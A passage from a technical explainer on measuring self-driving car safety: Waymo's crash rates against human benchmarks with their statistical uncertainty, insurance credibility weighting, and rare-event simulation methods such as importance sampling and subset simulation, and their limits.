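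| Austin | 555,000 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers (3% in the paper, because of rounding). This figure is based on two crashes. One fewer would have made the rate 48% lower than that of human drivers, and one more would have made it 55% higher. A fleet with a true crash rate 68% below that of human drivers would have two or more crashes over this distance about 13% of the time. The Austin result is therefore compatible with both a very safe fleet and a very dangerous one. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate was 84% below the company's benchmark.

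Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Its results table lists this as a 100% reduction, but the sample is small enough that human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes either.

### Fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a driverless car in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes for the period since then. It includes them in its category of serious crashes, so there should have been no more than three by June 2026, unless police reports for some are still pending.

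The table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound for each possible count in 271 million miles. Its last column shows how likely human drivers would be to have a count that low.

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 15% |

The human benchmark is 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, based on IIHS data in which human drivers had 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles. A record of zero or one fatal crash would show that Waymo's rate is lower, while two or three would be inconclusive.

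Using the national figure of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would change the conclusion, because even a record with no fatal crashes gives a bound of 1.11, which is slightly higher. But the national figure is a poor benchmark for a city taxi. It counts people killed, whereas the fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where speeds, pedestrian traffic and junctions differ from those on city streets.

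The benchmark of 2.2 has faults too. It covers 2021 to 2024, includes lorries and motorcycles, and averages over whole urban areas instead of the streets where Waymo drives. If the correct benchmark were 10% higher, even a record of two fatal crashes would show that Waymo's rate is lower.

Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and the arithmetic largely supports this. Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crash involvements over the distance Waymo has driven. A significant result would require Waymo to have one or none, and even if its true rate is 80% lower than the human rate, the chance of that is only 66%. The company has published its fatal-crash benchmarks in advance and plans to report the comparison once it has enough miles. This is good practice, because a company that had already seen the count could choose a flattering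 benchmark.

### Involvement and fault

All of these rates include crashes that the driverless car did nothing to cause. In the IIHS study, 28 of the 64 Waymo cars involved in crashes were stationary beforehand. The researchers thought that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in five more.

Rear-end crashes show the difference most clearly, because software can do much more to avoid hitting the car in front than to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, although this figure is based on two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but the interval for that result just includes no difference.

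Counting only crashes that were the car's fault requires judging who was at fault in each one, and the descriptions in the federal reports come from the operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared a language model's reading of these descriptions with separate data on which parts of the vehicles touched. The contact data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Human readers may do better, but they start from the same descriptions.

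Counting every crash a driverless car is involved in also captures harm that counting only at-fault crashes could miss. If a car brakes for a shadow and a lorry hits it from behind, the police may well blame the lorry driver. A fleet that did this often would be involved in many crashes but blamed for few of them.

Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because people claim against the party they hold responsible. Waymo's page describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. These reductions are at least as large as those for crash involvement, so the good results are unlikely to come only from being hit less often.

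### Choosing the human drivers

How driverless cars compare with human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark used. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, since its figure would still be about 4.6 without it.

Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly in the city of San Francisco. Dense streets have more crashes per mile, so the IIHS benchmark is probably too low for Waymo's routes. Waymo's weighting is better in principle, but it relies on a model of where crashes and traffic occur. Waymo's injury rate in the city is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below its own benchmark and about 47% below that of IIHS. Both benchmarks support the view that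 the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their expected crash rates for human drivers differ by a factor of five.

Some critics would prefer a benchmark that leaves out drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the overall human average doesn't make a car "safe". Police records show how many drunk drivers crashed, but nobody records how many miles drunk drivers covered, so researchers can't calculate the crash rate of sober drivers directly. Swiss Re could, however, compare Waymo with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo's reductions fell only from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for injuries.

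Driverless cars could also be compared with taxi drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Its data included only about a million miles of driverless Waymo trips. Waymo says there is still too little public data on taxis and ride-hailing to compare many kinds of crash.

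About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which lowers the injury figures because an empty car has no passengers to injure. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 45% of the crashes of occupied cars and 19% of those of empty cars. If people had been hurt as often in crashes of empty cars as in those of occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments fell by 82%, about as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't be the main explanation. Putting fewer people at risk also benefits the public, provided that the empty trips don't add too much traffic.

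### What if the company's data are wrong?

Waymo has a commercial interest in a good result, and both its own studies and the IIHS study rely on the mileage it reports. But even if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be 80%. The reduction would disappear only if the reported mileage were more than five times the true figure.

A more realistic concern is that operators may not report every crash. Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, failed to fully report a 2023 crash that injured a pedestrian, and later signed a consent order with NHTSA. But operators risk penalties for hiding a crash, and a crash that injures someone or deploys an airbag usually leaves other evidence, such as a police report or an insurance claim. Waymo also publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, so researchers can look for reported crashes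 that it left out.

Waymo's totals also combine several generations of software, and the latest version could be worse than the average. Subtracting the totals in one update from those in the next gives a rough check. Between April and June 2026, the cars drove 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 161 expected from human drivers. That is an 83% reduction, nearly the same as before. The calculation assumes that Waymo didn't revise its older counts, and three months is far too short to check fatal crashes the same way.

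### Operators that publish no mileage

Nobody can do these calculations for other US operators, because no national rule requires them to disclose their mileage. The IIHS study includes 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, and 64 for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, the counts don't show which company had the higher crash rate.

Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types in the 828 federally reported crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police reports on human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result is firmer because separate data on what the car hit confirm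 it. No such data exist for turning crashes, so that result depends on how well the language model sorted the descriptions.

The mix of crash types doesn't show how often crashes happen, because a fleet with twice the human rate of every type would have the same mix as human drivers. Jang can roughly compare rates of rear-end crashes by using the number of times a car is hit from behind as a stand-in for mileage, as in the emergency braking studies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, human drivers strike another car as often as they are struck, while automated cars struck another car only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. If automated cars are hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio makes them look safer than they are.

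The federal data can also mislead comparisons between companies. Waymo enters "none" in the driver field, while Cruise entered "remote" for its driverless cars, so selecting only "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself. Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159.

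### Failures that a good average hides

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. In a table of crash rates, this counts as one injury crash, the same as a crash that sprains a passenger's wrist. The Cruise crash exposed a specific, dangerous fault that the average crash rate over the preceding miles would not have predicted. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month.

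A fault that causes one fatal crash per 500 million miles has a 58% chance of causing none in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so at that pace such a fault would cause a fatal crash about every two and a half years, or more often in a larger fleet. The cars all run much the same software, so a fault may also affect many of them on the same day. The Poisson interval doesn't account for this because it assumes that crashes are independent.

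The published averages combine types of crash in which Waymo's cars improve on human drivers by very different amounts. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes showed the smallest improvement and made up nearly half of all the cars' injury crashes.

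The 95% reduction in serious crashes is evidence only about mapped city streets in mild weather. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

Investigating a single crash can reveal problems that average crash rates don't show. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries. This crash adds only one pedestrian injury to a count of about seven, compared with the 93 that human drivers would have had, but investigators can examine whether the car would do the same near other schools.

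### How insurers use old mileage in a new city

When a fleet enters a new city, an insurer has to set a price before it has a local record. Actuaries handle this with credibility weighting, which blends the new city's results with those from elsewhere. A common version goes back to the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann. Let $r$ be the ratio of the fleet's crashes to the number expected from human drivers. The blended estimate is

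$$\hat{r} = Z\,r_{\text{new}} + (1-Z)\,r_{\text{old}}, \qquad Z = \frac{E}{E+K}$$

where $E$ is the number of crashes that human drivers would be expected to have over the fleet's miles in the new city. The constant $K$ is the average ratio divided by its variance between cities. If the cities have nearly the same ratio, the variance is small and $K$ is large, so the old mileage keeps its weight for a long time. If they differ widely, the local record takes over quickly.

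Data from Waymo's five cities give a rough value for $K$. Waymo's ratios for injury crashes are 0.29 in Phoenix, 0.10 in San Francisco, 0.35 in Los Angeles, 0.16 in Austin and 0.13 in Atlanta. The average is about 0.20, and the standard deviation between cities, after removing chance variation, is about 0.10, which makes the variance about 0.01. Dividing the average by the variance gives a $K$ of about 20.

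Suppose the cars have six injury crashes over 5 million miles in a sixth city, where human drivers would have had 15. The local ratio is 0.40, twice the average for the earlier cities. The weight $Z$ on the local ratio is 15/35, or 43%, and the blended estimate is 0.29. The insurer should charge more than in the average earlier city, but not twice as much. If the local ratio is still 0.40 after 50 million miles, $Z$ is 88% and the estimate rises to 0.38.

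Serious crashes are so rare that mileage from the old cities outweighs the new city's record for much longer. If the ratios for serious crashes vary between cities in the same proportion, the new city's record would get half the weight only after about 375 million miles, more than Waymo has driven in all cities combined. In practice, an insurer would estimate the risk of serious crashes in a new city almost entirely from the old cities' records.

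This is reasonable only if the new city resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble one another, and five cities are a small sample for judging that. Waymo plans to start services in London, where traffic drives on the left, and Munich, where winters are snowy. An insurer in either city would have good reason to use a $K$ below 20 and to add a margin to the price until local claims come in.

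## Simulations that sample failures more often

A simulator can test a car over millions of miles without endangering anyone, but failures in a realistic simulation are as rare as on the road. Engineers therefore make failures more common in the simulation and mathematically correct the estimated failure rate. This can reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of thousands or more. However, the estimate can miss most of the failures and still have a small margin of error, and the method can't correct for a simulator that misrepresents the road.

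### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo sampling, draws $n$ scenarios from the operating distribution and takes the share that end in failure as the estimate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As a share of $p$, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

In $n$ independent runs that each fail with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$, and the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ when $p$ is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or $100/p$ runs. RAND's figure of 96 deaths came from the same formula.

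Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 this precisely takes 10 million runs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, call that prohibitive even for a single image classifier. Driving simulators are much slower. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, needed about 936 hours on several 36-core cloud servers to simulate about 3,500 laps of a test route. At that speed, 10 million laps would take about 300 years.

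### Importance sampling

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one simulated trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian on 5% of those trips. The crash rate is 5 per million trips. With importance sampling, an engineer makes pedestrians step out on one trip in ten, 1,000 times as often, and counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. In 10,000 trips, the car meets about 1,000 pedestrians and hits about 50. Those count as 0.05 crashes, and 0.05 divided by 10,000 is 5 per million, the correct rate. Plain simulation would take 10 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

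In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$R = \sum_x f(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $f(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over scenarios drawn from $q$. The estimate from $n$ simulated scenarios is therefore

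$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each failure counts in proportion to its weight $w$. The calculation works only if the sampling distribution $q$ is above zero wherever the system can fail, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states.

An ideal sampler would draw only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal $R$, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this sampler requires already knowing $R$, so engineers try to approximate it.

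A simple case shows how much they can save. Suppose that a car fails whenever a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds 5. The probability is 2.87 in 10 million, so plain simulation needs about 350 million draws for a 10% error. Now draw from a normal distribution centred at 5 instead, so that about half of the draws are failures. The weight of a draw is

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5-5x}$$

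which is 0.0000037 at 5 and falls to 0.000000025 at 6. The number of draws needed depends on how much the weighted results vary:

$$n = 100\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 f]}{R^2} - 1\right) = 100\left(\frac{5.49 \times 10^{-13}}{8.22 \times 10^{-14}} - 1\right) \approx 570$$

The numerator is $e^{25}$ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. So 570 draws give the same precision as 350 million.

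### A sampler that misses most of the failures

Suppose the car also fails when the variable is below −4.9. This adds 4.79 failures per 10 million, so the true rate is 7.66 per 10 million. The sampler centred at 5 would draw a value below −4.9 about once in $5 \times 10^{22}$ draws, so in practice it never finds these failures. After 570 draws, it still estimates about 2.87 per 10 million, with a stated error of 10%. After 57,000 draws, the stated error is 1%, but the estimate still leaves out 63% of the failures.

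Papers on driving simulation often describe their estimates as unbiased, and this estimate is unbiased too. If the engineer repeated the exercise endlessly, she would very occasionally draw a value below −4.9, with a weight of at least $10^{16}$, and these enormous results would bring the average up to 7.66. "Unbiased" describes only that average, so a single estimate can still be far from the truth.

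A common precaution is a defensive mixture, in which some of the draws come from the original distribution. If half do, every scenario is at least half as common in the simulation as in real use, so no weight can exceed 2. The engineer would then see a value below −4.9 about once in 4.2 million draws. The mixture prevents very large weights, but it finds the missing failures no faster than plain simulation. To find them faster, she needs a second sampler centred near −5, so she has to suspect that there are failures in that region. In driving, the failures above 5 might involve pedestrians who step out late, and the failures below −4.9 might involve reflections that the camera misreads.

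### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Splitting approaches a failure in stages, each fairly common given the one before. Engineers often use a form called subset simulation, with stages chosen so that about one run in ten gets from each to the next. The table shows six stages for a car that hits a pedestrian on one trip in a million. (The distances are invented.)

| Level | Closest approach to a pedestrian | Share of all trips |
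|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 8 m | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Under 5 m | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Under 3 m | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Under 1.5 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Under 0.5 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | Contact | 1 in a million |

The engineer first simulates 20,000 random trips and keeps the 2,000 that came closest to a pedestrian. She then generates 20,000 new trips by making small random changes to those 2,000, such as starting the pedestrian a moment later. She rejects any change that takes the gap back above 8 metres, and accepts the others by a rule that keeps the trips in their natural proportions. The closest tenth of the new trips defines the second level, and so on until the car hits someone. The failure rate is the product of the shares:

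$$R = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_6 \mid F_5) = 0.1^6$$

where $F_k$ is the event that a trip reaches level $k$.

The six levels of 20,000 trips take 120,000 trips in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation at a 10% relative error. Each further tenfold drop in the failure rate adds 20,000 trips. If the trips within each level were independent, the squared relative errors of the six levels would add up to $6 \times 0.9/(0.1 \times 20{,}000) = 0.0027$, which gives a relative error of about 5%. The real error is larger because many trips in a level branch from the same few earlier trips.

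Splitting depends on a score that shows how close a run came to failing. In the normal example, an engineer who used the variable itself as the score would discard everything below 1.28 at the first level and lose any chance of reaching −4.9. A car may also fail without any near misses first. Suppose it stops five metres short of every pedestrian it detects and hits the few it doesn't detect. The trips with the smallest gaps are then no closer to a crash than the rest.

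Wang and colleagues replace the hand-written score with a learned one. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close this list is to the lists for known failures. They tested the method on a program that reads handwritten digits, where plain simulation could provide the true failure rate for comparison. The method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the rate. The method needs labelled examples of failures at the start, so it may miss kinds of failure that aren't among them.

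### How samplers learn where to look

In the normal example, the engineer knew where to centre her sampler. If she hadn't, she could have found the centre by trial with the cross-entropy method. She starts with draws centred at 0 and keeps the tenth closest to failure, those above 1.28. Their average is 1.75, so she moves the centre there and draws again. From then on, she reweights the draws to match the original distribution before averaging the top tenth. The centre moves to 3.32, then 4.80, then 5.19, the average value of a failure above 5. Each move minimises the cross-entropy between the ideal sampler and hers, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another.

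A single bell curve can't be centered on failures at both 5 and −4.9. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a method that runs several samplers at once. The method assigns each draw to the sampler that fits it best, updates each sampler by the cross-entropy rule, and combines this with the levels of subset simulation.

If each run takes a lot of computation, engineers can train a surrogate, a quick statistical model that predicts the simulator's result. They usually use some runs to train the surrogate and others to estimate the failure rate. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the same runs for both and report accurate estimates from relatively few runs. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*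 (2025) uses a neural network to convert complicated scenarios into a simpler space, where failures are easier to sample. Its test cases are simulators of a robot, a car and an F-16 with a system that prevents it from flying into the ground.

All these samplers use the results of early runs to adjust where they sample next. If none of those runs comes near the failures at −4.9, the results won't direct later sampling there.

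### Long drives and multiplying weights

A drive consists of many decisions by many road users, and its weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. Suppose changing the traffic at one moment raises the average squared weight by 10%. Changing the traffic at five moments then multiplies that average by 1.6, and changing it at 100 moments multiplies the average by $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to this average, so a sampler that changes the traffic constantly can cancel all the savings from sampling failures more often.

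Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to this combination of rare events and very many variables. If 20 vehicles each make ten decisions a second, a minute of traffic involves 12,000 decisions, nearly all irrelevant to any crash.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), an early driving study, tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks for perception and control, on a simulated highway. The sampler adapted to the system by learning which traffic led to accidents, and was 2 to 20 times as fast as plain simulation. Speedups aren't comparable between studies, because the possible saving grows as failures become rarer. In the normal-distribution example, importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of about 610,000 when the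 threshold is 5, but only about 220 when it is 3.

Later work interfered with the simulated traffic less often. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre only at selected moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) improved this training in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for self-driving cars, they removed the long stretches of uneventful driving from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. They reported that the method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and they also tried it on a real car that responded to simulated traffic.

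Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, choose what to sample more often at each step based on the current situation. For example, a simulated driver might brake hard more often only when the tested car is close behind. On four systems that make a series of decisions, their estimates were closer to the simulator's failure rate than those of plain simulation and earlier importance sampling methods.

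### A test of Autoware in simulated traffic

Liu and colleagues published the latest of these driving studies in two parts in October 2026. They tested Autoware.Universe, an openly available driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. The conditions were easy, with a speed limit of 30 mph, daylight and dry weather.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the sampler in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. At each moment, it estimates how likely each surrounding vehicle is to make each possible manoeuvre, and how likely that manoeuvre is to end in a crash with the tested car. It multiplies these two probabilities and adds up the results for each vehicle. It then picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other vehicles drive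 normally.

Over the roughly 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan's crash records is about 1,000 times lower, at 3.00 per million miles. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the simulator counts contacts below 5 mph and many such crashes never enter official records, but this can't plausibly explain a factor of 1,000.

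The crash rate of a system this dangerous is easy to measure. Plain simulation would need about 33,000 miles to estimate it with a 10% error, compared with 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result therefore doesn't show how well the sampler would work on a car that a company might put on the road.

The sampler estimates how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash by using a model of human drivers in place of the tested car. It therefore produces more of the situations that are dangerous for people, but failures peculiar to the software appear only about as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a study in which over 90% of crashes of self-driving cars involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, making other drivers behave badly increases the frequency of only a small share of the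 failures.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Searching for failures is easier than estimating their rate, because an engineer who only wants an example can ignore how often it would occur. Ray and Thakkar describe a test that finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain at which an aircraft's ground warning sounds too late. The test proves that the fault exists, but whether the system meets its reliability requirement depends on how often aircraft get into that situation. They point out that the rate can matter even when engineers know how to repair the fault, since changing a certified component may mean certifying it again.

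Liu and colleagues' study of Autoware included a search of this kind. They tested 14 skills in chosen scenarios, and Autoware passed six. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crossing in 79% of the test cases, and hit none of those who used one. The testers left out the easy cases and sampled the hardest ones most densely, so the 79% doesn't measure how often Autoware would fail on the road. A car could fail 79% of these cases and still seldom hit anyone on roads where such cases are rare enough.

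A car that passes every case of a skill receives a certificate with a stated confidence level. That level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Most of the openly available autopilots that Li and colleagues tested weren't consistent in this way, so the assumption is doubtful for this type of software.

A search can also produce tests that are too hard. Li and colleagues object that most tests built around critical scenarios create situations the vehicle can't physically handle, such as a car that cuts in closer than the brakes allow. A developer learns nothing useful when the vehicle fails these tests. Importance sampling doesn't have this problem, because it weights unavoidable crashes so that they count only as often as they would really happen. These crashes belong in a comparison with human drivers, who have them too.

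The simulated laps were meant to measure a rate, but they also revealed faults that the chosen scenarios had not. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a new path around a vehicle that had edged into its way. This happened only when the two vehicles were in very specific positions. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### Which methods give an upper bound

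Importance sampling and splitting usually produce an estimate with an approximate margin of error, which can be badly misleading, as the example with failures below −4.9 shows. A valid upper bound has to hold even if the sampler has missed some failures.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive such a bound. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure rate is no higher than

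$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the importance sampling estimate from $N$ runs, $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results, and $W$ is the largest possible weight. The runs must be independent, and the engineer must be able to calculate the probability of each scenario both in real use and in the simulation. A defensive mixture keeps $W$ finite. They tried the bound on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must brake to avoid the one ahead. It approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary binomial bound as the number of runs grew.

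For very rare failures, however, the bound requires many runs. At 95% confidence the last term is about $8.6\,W/N$, and the bound can't be lower than that. If half of the draws come from the original distribution, $W$ is 2, and a bound of one in a million takes at least 17 million runs. The rule of three gives the same bound after only 3 million failure-free runs of plain simulation. By this arithmetic, the new bound becomes tighter than the one from plain simulation only when plain simulation would already have produced about 100 failures.

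An engineer who knows nothing about where the system fails can't get a better guaranteed bound than plain simulation gives, whichever scenarios she samples more often. Probabilities add up to one, so making some scenarios more common in the simulation makes others less common, and the failures could all be among those others.

Proving part of a system safe can give a tighter valid bound. The tool by Ray and Thakkar does this for programs that always give the same output for the same input. Importance sampling can replace plain sampling in that tool if its estimate comes with a valid bound. For robots and cars, He and colleagues similarly propose proving safety in scenarios simple enough to allow a proof and sampling the rest. They acknowledge that such proofs are still very hard to obtain for complex systems.

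Some guarantees give only a lower bound on the failure rate, which is of little use to a regulator who wants to know how dangerous the system could be. Wang and colleagues derive what they call an upper envelope for their splitting method. It limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate, and it remains valid if the engineer stops early. The inequality they use implies, at 95% confidence, that the estimate is less than 20 times the true rate. If the estimate is one in a million, the true rate is therefore probably above one in 20 million.

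### The gap between simulator and road

Even a valid bound from a simulation applies only to the simulated car in simulated traffic. He and colleagues split the possible error into three parts:

$$R \le \hat{R} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{vehicle}} + E_{\text{traffic}}$$

A simulated crash rate can be wrong because the number of runs is limited, because the simulated car differs from the real one, or because the simulated surroundings differ from real ones. Importance sampling and splitting reduce only the first error. Suppose a simulation gives one crash per million miles with a 10% sampling error, and 60% of those crashes involve another driver running a red light. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the real rate is 1.6 per million miles, and the error from the traffic model is six times the sampling error.

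Rare behaviour is the hardest part of traffic to model because there is so little data on it. Suppose the engineers in the normal example estimated the variable's standard deviation from 200 observations, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 5%.

| True standard deviation | Probability of exceeding 5, per 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 1.00 | 2.9 |
| 1.05 | 9.6 |

An error of 5% in the standard deviation changes the failure rate by a factor of three or four. The engineers can calculate the middle figure as precisely as they like, but the true rate could still be any of the three. The table also assumes that the variable is normally distributed as far out as 5, where the engineers may have no observations (the next section covers fitting such tails). A lender who simulates recession losses has the same difficulty.

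In the Autoware study, simulated human drivers crash because, at each time step, every vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of the different errors over several rounds until the simulated crashes matched real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the traffic is realistic, but if the statistics used for the adjustment overlap with those records, the match shows mainly that the adjustment worked.

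A model of human drivers can also produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons. Human drivers who look at their phones may drift across a lane for several seconds, while a simulated driver who ignores one nearby vehicle still steers perfectly. A self-driving car might handle one well and the other badly, and comparing the model's crash total with the human total wouldn't reveal this.

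The simulated car also differed from a real one because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact position of every object. The estimated crash rate therefore leaves out every crash in which the car fails to detect something, including crashes with undetected pedestrians, which concern regulators of emergency braking. The real rate could be even higher than one crash per 330 miles.

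### Checks on the simulator

He and colleagues suggest separate checks for the car and its surroundings. For the car, engineers can run the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, and trace any difference to perception, decisions or control. For the surroundings, they can estimate how often each kind of scenario occurs in real data relative to the simulation, and improve the model where that ratio is far from one. They also recommend repeating the whole calculation after every software update.

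Comparing individual simulated runs with real ones is informative only after many runs. Suppose that engineers recreate 300 randomly chosen dangerous situations on a track, and the car's result agrees with the simulator's every time. By the rule of three, the two could still disagree in up to 1% of such situations. If a car meets one every 1,000 miles, it could have up to 10 crashes per million miles that the simulator doesn't predict, more than three times the human rate in Michigan.

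At Mcity, a real car drives round an empty track while its software receives simulated traffic, so the brakes, tyres and steering are real. Liu and colleagues drove several laps this way with Autoware and saw crashes similar to those in the simulator, but they don't report a crash rate. They again bypassed the car's perception. The facility can also insert the simulated vehicles into the camera images, which would test perception too, if the vehicles look real enough.

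Researchers need to test the traffic model on data they didn't use to build it. They could fit the model to crashes in Ann Arbor, then use it to predict the rate and types of crash in another city. A close match there would be much stronger evidence for the model than a close match in Ann Arbor.

An operator with a large fleet can check the whole simulation at once by using it to predict how many crashes its cars would have had on the roads they have already driven, then comparing that with the actual number. Waymo's driverless cars have had about 185 injury crashes, enough to show whether a simulated injury rate is wrong by more than about 15%. They have had at most a few fatal crashes, too few to check a simulated fatality rate the same way.

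## Extrapolating from near misses

Cars have far more near misses than crashes, so a test of ordinary length records many near misses. Engineers can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to model how near misses become less frequent as they get closer to a collision. They can then extend this pattern to the point of contact to estimate a crash rate, even if the test recorded no crashes. The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the pattern, and it leaves out crashes that don't begin like the recorded near misses.

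The theory's first applications were in civil engineering. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of engineers with ten years of sea-level records who must build a barrier that will hold for 100 years. They can't wait for a flood that would overtop it, so they use how often the sea has come close to estimate how often such a flood will occur.

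### Measuring how close a near miss was

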